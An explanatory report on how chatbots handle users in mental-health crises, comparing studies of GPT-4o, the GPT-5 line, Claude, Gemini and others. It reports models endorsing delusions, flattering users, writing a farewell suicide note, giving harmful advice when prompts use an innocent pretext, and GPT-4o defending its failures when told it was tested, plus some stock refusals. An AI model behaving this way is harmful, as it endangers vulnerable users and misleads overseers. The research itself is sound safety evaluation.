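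Gemini failed even though it seems to have had the knowledge it needed. It tried to limit the harm while treating the delusion as real. For instance, it urged Lee to keep taking his medication, telling him this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. When the researchers told each model that they were testing it, Gemini described its failures accurately, while GPT-4o defended its conduct.

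Longer conversations widened the gap between models. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full transcript, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2's safety score, however, improved from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns. Without any history, GPT-5.2 could be too charitable. For example, it took Lee's belief in his special mission as a metaphor and offered to turn it into a creative manifesto. The earlier turns gave it more evidence that he was ill. Testing only opening messages would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and GPT-5.2 look less safe.

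Claude Opus 4.5 did well overall but not consistently. After the full transcript, a few of its replies accepted parts of the delusion in order to argue against acting on it, much as Gemini's did. Nicholls and colleagues note that Opus 4.5's growing warmth might deepen a user's dependence as well as make the advice easier to accept. Their study had no real users, so they couldn't tell which effect would be stronger.

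According to IBTimes UK, Nicholls has argued that the gap between companies points to engineering and alignment choices rather than a flaw in the technology. The results show that by late 2025 a company could avoid these failures, but not which choices made the difference, because the five models differ in too many ways.

### Does the result depend on Lee?

The study's main weakness is that it rests on one man, one delusion and one transcript, with a single reply in nearly every condition. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises it for including only five models and for using a less controlled script that adapted to the chatbot's answers. All five models received the same finished transcript, so the criticism of the script matters less for their ranking than for how well their scores would generalise to other users.

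*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. The University of Washington team built a patient simulator from 516 published psychotherapy cases. It represents each patient as a network of thoughts, feelings and behaviours that trigger one another. For example, anxiety might lead someone to withdraw, which might worsen the anxiety. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients for 15 minutes each and rated their authenticity at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

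The team then ran long conversations between 42 of these simulated users and three models, and scored the replies with the scheme from the Lee study. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk and the highest safety, GPT-4o had the highest risk, and Gemini 3 Pro came between them. Both studies therefore found an advantage for Claude over GPT-4o. Gemini looks somewhat better here than in the Lee study, where its scores were close to GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues didn't test a newer OpenAI model, so they could not check the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

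They also warn that their safety estimates are only as good as the simulator. A simulated patient who convinces a clinician for 15 minutes may behave unlike a real person over weeks of messages. Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on messages from real users. GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 36.7% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%, although not every behaviour the researchers measured became rarer.

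## Where have newer models stayed the same or got worse?

Newer models miss fewer crises than older ones, but some are more likely to give advice or supply risky material, and most still leave out some of the help clinicians would want. The clearest regressions are in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which came out in the same months as the company's largest reported improvements.

### GPT-4o against the first GPT-5

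In late August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52, according to The Guardian (2025). When the researchers asked for a fictional suicide note to someone's parents, GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote one. Newer models still handled such requests poorly when Transluce tested them a year later.

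The difference of 11 replies (52.5% against 43.3%) could be due to chance. Two equally risky models would differ by at least that much about one time in six if their results were independent. The 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-5 being 3 percentage points better to 22 points worse.

That calculation doesn't account for both models having answered the same prompts. A paired test is better because it uses only the prompts where one model failed and the other didn't. If GPT-5 alone failed on 18 prompts and GPT-4o alone on 7, the difference would still be 11, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 35 and 24, the same difference would not be unusual. We can't tell from the two totals how the failures were split, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous and no evidence that it was safer.

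The CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, compared with only 9% for GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. That difference is far too large to be luck, and the CCDH took it as a sign that OpenAI was trading safety for user retention. The harm these invitations did is harder to judge, because both harmful and helpful offers keep a conversation going. Offering to extend a list of dangerous advice is a crisis failure, but offering to help someone decide whom to call tonight may be good care.

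OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect its early October changes, which included the updated GPT-5 and routing to safer models. According to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, it also said that the CCDH had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI is right about the timing. It deployed the update on 3 October, more than a month after the test. When the results appeared on 14 October, ChatGPT no longer ran the tested version by default, though people in crisis had been using it for about two months.

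### From refusal to safe completion

According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), the CCDH blamed OpenAI's switch to "safe completion", a training method introduced with GPT-5. The CCDH claimed that this method prevents unsafe replies less well than the older method of refusing.

Under the older method, a model learns to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that this works for obviously harmful requests but poorly for "dual-use" ones, which could come from a hobbyist or an attacker. Someone who asks how to ignite a firework might be preparing a display or building a bomb, and a model trained this way has to guess which.

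Safe completion training judges the safety of the model's reply rather than the user's request. During post-training, a reply that breaks OpenAI's safety policies gets a penalty, which is larger for more serious violations. A reply that follows the policies gets a reward for being helpful. A refusal can also get this reward if it includes an explanation and safe alternatives. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as the policies allow.

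OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and that its remaining unsafe replies were less severe. These results don't rebut the CCDH's findings, which compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The method also seems better suited to questions about fireworks than to users in crisis. A model can make a reply about a firing circuit safer for every reader by leaving out the technical details. A farewell note has no such details to remove, so a policy based mainly on the content of the reply could allow the model to write one.

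The CCDH also found that GPT-5 often put a warning right beside the risky material, and called this a "token gesture", Quinn reports.

Still, nobody has shown that safe completion caused the CCDH's result. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one with each method, and give both the same crisis prompts.

### The CCDH prompts on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

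Later OpenAI models did worse than GPT-5 on prompts of this kind. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, gave the CCDH's prompts to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, three models from other companies, and Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They then repeated the prompts with a simple pretext that made the request sound innocent. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies without and with the pretext.

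| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 / 13 | 18 / 34 | 31 / 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 / 54 | 58 / 83 | 54 / 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 / 23 | 54 / 52 | 45 / 43 |
| Ash | 0.4 / 10 | 8.4 / 18 | 9.9 / 8.8 |

GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies to plain prompts about suicide or self-harm 44% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 but still worse than GPT-5. Even the difference between GPT-5's 13% and Ash's 10% was statistically significant, so the number of replies must have been large, and chance is a poor explanation for GPT-5.1's much higher rate.

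OpenAI's own tests did not show this regression. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly higher on self-harm than the October version of GPT-5. The results most likely differ because the tests measure different things. OpenAI counts violations of its own policies, while the CCDH's standard may also count general information that those policies permit. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to about 20% of the plain prompts here, averaged over the three topics, compared with 53% of the prompts in the CCDH's own test. Differences in scoring or version may explain that gap too.

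Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work at Slingshot AI, so the team had an interest in making general-purpose models look worse than Ash. It had no obvious interest in making GPT-5.1 look worse than GPT-5, so the comparison between OpenAI's models is more trustworthy than the comparison with Ash.

Ash's low rates are also partly due to how little it says. In another of the team's tests, the models answered 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. The three GPT models directly answered every question in the lowest-risk group, while Ash did so only about 5% of the time. Caution is more valuable in the high-risk group, where direct answers rose from 34% for GPT-5 to 79% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 56% for GPT-5.2. In the highest-risk group, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly, while GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, mostly because of a single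 question.

All the models scored close to 100% on two further tests, one of plainly unsafe requests and the other of attempts to trick the model over several messages. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen no regression.

Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations between Ash and real users. The clinicians found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The team calculated that Ash fails to do so in at most 0.5% of all conversations, but most of those involve no crisis. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 46% among crisis conversations.

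### Better at noticing danger, looser with advice

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users protested that its successors had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, including job loss, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each scenario had ten fixed user messages, and each model went through every scenario five times, producing 2,100 replies in total.

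An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. Three of them matter most here:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. Crisis detection improved and advice safety declined, both significantly and by similar amounts relative to the spread of the scores.

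The averages understate how much the models differed in the hardest scenarios. GPT-4o was more likely to miss danger. When a simulated child began to disclose self-harm, its crisis detection score was 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to say too much, and in the panic attack scenario its advice safety score was 7.64, about two points below GPT-4o's.

The weighted overall score hides this trade-off. It rose only from 9.07 to 9.20, which was not statistically significant, and mostly because crisis detection had the largest weight, 30%. If all six measures were weighted equally, the models would score almost the same. The heavier weight on crisis detection is defensible, because failing to notice that a child is in danger is usually worse than giving a little too much advice about panic attacks.

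The rubric for advice safety also penalises a model for giving advice on matters better left to professionals, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the advice was harmful. The scores came from EmpathyC, a commercial scoring tool, and both authors work at a company called Keido Labs, so an independent team should repeat the scoring. The models also differed in size as well as generation. GPT-4o was a full-sized model and the two successors tested were small, so the larger GPT-5 might have handled advice differently.

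### Recognising a crisis without completing the help

Models may recognise a crisis and still omit something important. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the team ran them on 25 models. A language model drafted a checklist for most conversations. The clinicians rewrote these drafts heavily and weighted each checklist item by importance. Three automated judges decided which items each final reply met.

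The typical model met 71.4% of the weighted items and the best met 88.4%. Models did very well when they only had to avoid something, and much worse when they had to act:

| What the reply should do | Typical (median) model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
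| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the reply lacked at least one step towards help that the clinician had asked for.

The press made this finding sound worse than it was. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources, and UA.News, in *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, wrote that they offered no useful resources in about 35% of dialogues. The researchers examined 200 of these dialogues and found that 94.5% pointed the user to human help at some point, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route to help, equivalent to about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. The common failure was generic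 or incomplete guidance, such as giving a hotline number when the user also needed someone to stay with them.

Even that failure may matter, particularly because the models did no better when the user had moved from suicidal thoughts to planning. But the score is a rough guide to quality. Clinicians rated some of the replies, and the ones they would have sent met 66.5% of the items on average, only slightly more than the 58.2% met by the ones they would not have sent.

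Nearly all the models were recent, so the test can't show whether incomplete help has become more or less common since GPT-4o. It does include a few pairs of neighbouring versions. In one pair, Meta's Muse Spark, the score fell from 88.4% in version 1.2 to 84.9% in version 1.3. But version 1.2 wrote unusually long replies, and longer replies tend to meet more items. When scores were adjusted for length, version 1.3 scored slightly higher.

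Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5, 71.6% against 69.4%, because it answered more often. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 2.3 points lower because its replies were slightly less complete. Fable 5 returned an empty reply in up to 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the text, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the filter was Anthropic's or part of the service they used to reach the model. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations with increasingly agitated users but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

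Lack of skill explains few of the omissions. The researchers showed each of 22 models its own reply beside a clinician's reply that included something the model had left out. When told what was missing, the models could nearly always identify the reply that had it. Without that hint, they usually chose their own reply as the better one. The models seem to judge replies by a different standard than the clinicians do, and the experiment can't show which standard is right.

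### Fixes that don't carry over

A chatbot can also become safer in one way and riskier in another because the same behaviour affects people differently. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, their *Nature Medicine* audit of nine chatbots. Reassurance may comfort a depressed person. It also relieves someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether a door handle is contaminated, but the relief encourages them to ask again, and this cycle helps keep the disorder going.

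Weilnhammer and colleagues scored each conversation on 13 kinds of risk. Newer chatbots were safer overall, except for Grok 4, which had the highest score for concerning behaviour of the nine chatbots. They also found trade-offs between risks, and conclude that reducing one kind can make another worse. This is plausible, but the evidence is a pattern across existing chatbots and doesn't show that any particular update had this effect. To confirm it, a developer would have to reduce one risk in a model and measure the others again.

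*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) gave six models pairs of simulated conversations in which the user was equally distressed but expressed a delusion in only one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41 to 61% for the four open-weight models. Some models were also less likely to refer the user to help when the user expressed a delusion, by a factor of up to 4.5. The study also tested possible fixes.

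Having a model assess the user's distress before replying made its replies safer in the ordinary conversations, but not when the distress was linked to a delusion. Endorsement fell significantly only when the model assessed whether the user was delusional and also received guidance on how to respond. A safeguard that checks for sadness or fear may therefore do little for someone who believes that self-harm has a spiritual purpose.

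Models might also avoid endorsing delusions by becoming dismissive. Aquilina and colleagues scored replies for dismissing the user's emotions, but human raters agreed only weakly on this measure (an alpha of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.77 to 0.88 on the safety measures. This makes it hard to tell whether safer models are also more dismissive. Keeman and Keeman found no loss of empathy in OpenAI's newer models, but their scores also came from an automated judge.

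## Is it capability or safety training that lowers the failure rate?

GPT-5.4 endorses delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, and it is also better at most other tasks. But OpenAI also changed the post-training between the two models, and probably the data, the size and the safeguards around the model. These changes confound the comparison, so we can't tell from it whether greater capability, safety training or something else lowered the failure rate.

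The October 2025 update to GPT-5 comes close to isolating the effect of post-training, and it suggests that post-training can lower the failure rate without much gain in capability. It is harder to find a model that became far more capable while its safety training stayed the same, because developers usually revise both. The next best evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, release dates and reasoning settings on the same conversations.

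### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues did this in August 2026 with DelusionEval, which they built from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They cut the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they looked for stretches where the original chatbot often showed it. Eight team members checked the candidates and removed personal details, keeping up to 50 stretches per behaviour. This left 589 different conversation histories.

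The researchers then replayed each history to 18 model configurations. The tested model receives the user's first message and replies. The judge scores the reply, and the software discards it. Next, the model receives the first message, the original chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and so on to the end of the stretch. Every model therefore responds to the same real messages at the same points. But because another chatbot helped to derail the conversation, the test can't show whether the tested model would have let it go that far.

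The behaviours fall into five groups: sycophantic, delusional, relationship, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. "Delusional" includes endorsing a delusion, making false claims about the chatbot's sentience or abilities, and mystical talk. "Relationship" covers professing love or friendship and claiming a unique bond with the user.

The automated judge was GPT-5.1. Moore and colleagues report a level of agreement between their method and human annotators that is almost identical to their appendix figure for a Gemini model. For GPT-5.1, the appendix lists slightly higher raw agreement (79.8%) but a lower kappa (0.509). Random errors by the judge would mostly make differences between models harder to detect. But a judge that scored replies from its own model family more generously could create differences, so it would be worth repeating the scoring with another company's model.

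### Newer, larger and slower models

The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour. Lower is better in the first column of figures and higher is better in the last. Romantic interest can deepen a vulnerable user's attachment, though it is not always a crisis failure.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
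| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.2 | 14.3 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4.0 | 26.0 | 63.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 53.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
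| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 14.0 |

In OpenAI's models, delusional behaviours taken together rose from 32.3% of replies in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. Most of what remains in GPT-5.4 is mystical talk, since it almost never endorses a delusion outright. Between versions 2.5 and 3.1 of Google's Gemini, the share of replies endorsing a delusion nearly halved in Pro but rose by 14 percentage points in the cheaper Flash-Lite. If general capability gains between generations were enough to lower the failure rate, both should have improved.

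Larger models did not reliably do better either. GPT-5.4 mini had less delusional behaviour (11.2%) than either the full model (15.6%) or the smaller nano (18.0%). The gap between mini and the full model is 4.4 points (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3), so it is small but probably real. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash-Lite by 8.2 points. Relationship behaviour was about twice as common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the smaller Haiku 4.5 (13.6%), although those two also differ in generation. Moore and colleagues reran the comparisons they highlight 18 times, leaving out a different person's logs each time, and no comparison changed direction.

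A low score for bad behaviour can mislead, as it does with the two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The small model endorses delusions half as often as the large one, but it also hardly ever discourages self-harm, so it seems to engage less, whether helpfully or harmfully. Larger models may be better at picking up a role and staying in it. In one conversation history, a user told the chatbot that they had always said they would make it feel things. GPT-5.4 mini replied that it has no feelings in the human sense, while the full GPT-5.4 agreed that the user had made it feel. Moore and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and one pair of replies can't establish that larger models are better at holding a role.

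More reasoning made little difference. Moore and colleagues found that switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to its high setting cut delusional behaviour by 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 0.4, so any benefit is probably modest. The effect on relationship behaviour was similar. Qwen's reasoning text is visible, and it sometimes included a justification for a bad reply. When a user believed the chatbot was alive, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim sentience as a scientific fact but could do so inside the story.

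These results make it unlikely that size or reasoning caused the improvement since GPT-4o. Post-training is the more likely cause, since the October update had already shown how much post-training can reduce failures. But the results don't rule out that a minimum level of capability is also needed. Even GPT-5.4 nano may be better than GPT-4o at many tasks, so all three GPT-5.4 models could be above that minimum.

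### Why every model beats the original transcripts

All the tested models showed less sycophantic, delusional, relationship and harm-facilitating behaviour than the original chatbots had. But Moore and colleagues picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and much of the apparent progress comes from that selection. The same problem affects OpenAI's tests, which were built from past failures.

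GPT-4o produced most of the original replies, so rerunning it shows how large the effect is. The original replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same users again. Moore and colleagues point out that the replay also lacks the memory, hidden instructions and exact model version behind the original conversations, which may have made the original replies worse. Whatever the causes, about half of the 71-point gap between the original replies and GPT-5.4 has nothing to do with a newer model. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the rerun GPT-4o is fairer and leaves a gap of 35 points.

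Even that comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o. The histories are mostly conversations in which GPT-4o went wrong, so they may bring out its particular weaknesses more than those of other models. This could also explain part of the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o.

For discouraging self-harm, the selection should instead favor the original chatbots, because the team chose stretches of conversation in which the original had done this at least once. The originals still discouraged self-harm only 28% of the time, against 70% for GPT-5.4, so this improvement is more convincing.

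### Good handling from a small model

Good crisis handling doesn't seem to require a large model. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, came first of five models in a test by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*. They drew 2,046 messages at random from more than 239,000 in public mental health datasets and gave each one to every model three times, with no earlier conversation and no instructions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

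| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The averages make all five models look better in crises than they are, because about 60% of the messages involved no crisis. The judge's ratings are also imprecise. They came within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts came that close to each other 95% of the time. The gap between GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between either of them and Grok on self-harm is large enough to be.

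GPT-4o-mini came last on average, mostly because it gave stock replies. It often told suicidal users that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, and the judge rated these replies as only partly appropriate. GPT-5-nano more often gave concrete crisis resources and simple ways to calm down. Both are small models from the same company, so the difference seems to come more from training than from size.

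Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues show that a small model, GPT-5-nano, can answer single messages well. They conclude that safety engineering matters more than scale, but their results can't establish why the model did well, because it is also a year newer than GPT-4o-mini and may have been trained on a larger model's replies. If so, developing good crisis handling might require a large model, even if a small one can deliver it. Single messages are also the easiest case, since the model has no long history to interpret.

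### Early findings on size and sycophancy

Some of the first research suggested that larger models were more prone to sycophancy, with Perez and colleagues (2022) reporting that they were more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this tendency was already present after the initial training on text, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy also grew with size in Google's PaLM models, but that further training to follow instructions increased it. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist then reran part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's models. Those without post-training showed little or no sycophancy, and only later models trained to follow instructions clearly agreed with users.

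*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a 52-billion-parameter model from the 2022 research through reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards replies that score highly with a model of human preferences. The model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to change its answers to suit them. Its tendency to repeat the user's mistakes showed no clear trend.

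Yao and colleagues think these studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open-weight models, saved at different stages of training, and added remarks such as "I think the answer is B". For each question they calculated how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one:

lead = log(probability of own answer) − log(probability of suggested answer)

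A user's remark can change a model's answer only if it removes that answer's whole lead over the user's suggestion, measured here as the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggestion 10%, a lead of about 2.1. Another gives them 50% and 25%, a lead of about 0.7. If the remark reduces both leads by 1.5, only the second model changes its answer.

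Post-training made the leads between two and twenty times larger, depending on the model and the questions. The models therefore changed their answers less often, even though the user's remark influenced them at least as much as before. This means the rate of bad answers can fall without the user's influence on the model getting any weaker. Larger versions of two of the families, with up to 72 billion parameters, followed the same pattern, and size alone made the models only slightly less likely to change their answers.

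Post-training had the opposite effect once a model had answered. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without post-training mostly kept the answer, while every post-trained model abandoned it more often than the version it was trained from.

This finding comes from exam questions, which differ greatly from a crisis, and from mostly small models. Still, a user who insists on a delusion after the chatbot has questioned it applies much the same pressure. If the finding carries over, post-training can create crisis failures as well as remove them. That would fit the rise and fall in OpenAI's scores better than any steady effect of model size.

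### Does capability make safety training work better?

Greater capability more plausibly lowers the failure rate by helping safety training work than by making a model safe on its own. Safety training can teach a model what to do in a crisis, but the model has to notice the crisis first. A more capable model might connect a harmless-looking request, such as a checklist for rehoming a dog, with a despairing remark the user made weeks earlier. The same safety training would then help in more conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better when intent emerges only from the whole conversation. This fits the argument, though OpenAI changed the model's training as well as its capability.

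Recognizing a crisis does not ensure that a model responds well to it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had three models sort messages into types of crisis, then chose GPT-4o-mini as their judge. It agreed best with human experts, narrowly ahead of GPT-5-nano, yet its own replies had the lowest average score. The researchers also found that models sometimes treated an indirect message as an ordinary request for information even when they could label it as a crisis. Models may not check for danger in a conversation unless asked to.

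In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by telling models about the danger. They gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide and self-harm under four conditions: the post alone, with labels describing its suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol written with clinicians, or with both. An automated judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the user's distress or giving false information, and counted it as risky if it had at least one.

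The labels made the models more likely to engage but not safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, the share of risky replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 39.4% to 56.7%. Some models made fewer errors of one kind but more of another. On posts from X, Google's Gemma-3-27B ignored distress about half as often once it had the label, but its inaccurate replies rose from 13.6% to 63.2%, partly because it suggested unsuitable resources or escalated needlessly. The protocol alone significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the protocol with the labels did so in all 24. Most of the benefit came from telling the model how to respond. Similarly, Aquilina and colleagues found that with delusions, an assessment of the user helped only when it came with guidance.

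This weakens the argument for capability but doesn't refute it. People who post on a suicide forum usually make their distress plain, so the labels gave the models little new information. Goel and colleagues also used mostly small models, and their protocol and their list of faults rest on similar ideas of a good reply, which may exaggerate the protocol's benefit. Their experiment shows that a model can know about a danger and still respond badly, but not how many indirect dangers a weaker model would miss.

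To isolate the effect, researchers would need base models of several sizes, trained on the same data. They would give each size the same general post-training, add identical crisis training to one copy and leave it out of another, then test every copy on both open and indirect signs of danger. These hypothetical failure rates for indirect danger would support the argument:

| Model | Without crisis training | With crisis training |
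|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 40% |
| Large | 50% | 10% |

Crisis training lowers the failure rate by 20 points in the small model and 40 in the large one. If it removed the same share of failures from both, greater capability would not have made the training more effective. If the large model failed much less often even without crisis training, capability would be reducing failures on its own. The GPT-5.4 family provides something like the right-hand column, the models with crisis training, but OpenAI has published no matching versions without it and may not have trained the three sizes identically.

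To test whether recognition explains the difference, the researchers could add a condition in which they tell the small crisis-trained model that the user is in danger. If its failure rate then fell from 40% to about 10%, the large model's advantage would come from noticing the danger. If the rate stayed near 40%, the advantage would come from how the large model responds after noticing.

Outside researchers could first try this comparison without a developer's help, because open-weight families such as Qwen2.5 include base models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They could test the base models with simulated users, so that nobody in danger would have to talk to one. Only the large developers could repeat the comparison on their most capable models, where recognising indirect danger might matter most.

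## Does sending distressed users to reasoning models help?

Sending distressed users to a reasoning model probably helped at first, because in September 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model handled crises better than its everyday model. By early October, OpenAI had retrained the everyday model and was sending most distressed users to it instead. OpenAI has published no failure rate for the rerouted conversations, so the evidence comes mainly from the models' test scores.

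### How the routing worked

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, software that chooses between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would also pass conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking, when the system detected signs of "acute distress". It would do this regardless of which model the user had selected.

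OpenAI was testing the router by late September, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Suppose a woman who has selected GPT-4o asks for a pasta recipe, then writes that she can't face tomorrow. GPT-4o answers the first message, but the router may send the second to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such moments. The switch is temporary and applies message by message, so GPT-4o may well answer her next question about the pasta. ChatGPT tells her which model is active only if she asks.

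OpenAI had announced rerouting for "acute distress", but The Decoder pointed out that Turley's wider trigger covered any conversation on "sensitive or emotional topics". heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger rerouting. Users also found that some messages were going to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". The name suggests a chat model, so some rerouted messages may never have reached a reasoning model.

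### Why a reasoning model might do better

OpenAI trains its reasoning models with a method called deliberative alignment. The model learns the company's written safety rules and practises applying them in its intermediate text before it answers. For example, a user might feel invincible after two nights without sleep and want to drive around the clock. A fast model might match his excitement, while a reasoning model could first connect the lack of sleep with the rules on possible mania, then suggest rest.

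OpenAI says its tests found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist adversarial prompts, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Some of that resistance may carry over to conversations with distressed users, who usually aren't trying to trick the model but can still put pressure on it, as when a man insists for the tenth time that his neighbours are sending him signals.

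Outside tests are less encouraging. More reasoning barely reduced GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour in the study by Moore and colleagues. The reasoning model o4-mini detected crises better than GPT-4o but gave slightly less safe advice.

OpenAI's own scores do support the original router. The table compares OpenAI's November 2025 scores for the everyday and reasoning versions of GPT-5, as percentages of acceptable replies.

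| Test | GPT-5 Instant (August) | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1 | 46.6 | 94.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 81.2 | 98.6 |
| Self-harm, intent | 89.3 | 95.9 | 89.3 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 85.8 | 97.9 | 94.3 |

Moving a user from the August version of Instant to Thinking would have cut failures on the self-harm instructions test from 14.2% to 2.1%. On the mental health test, failures would have fallen from 74.9% to 53.4%, so the model meant to be safer would still have failed more than half the cases. These results may overstate the gains if many of the past failures used to build the tests came from Instant.

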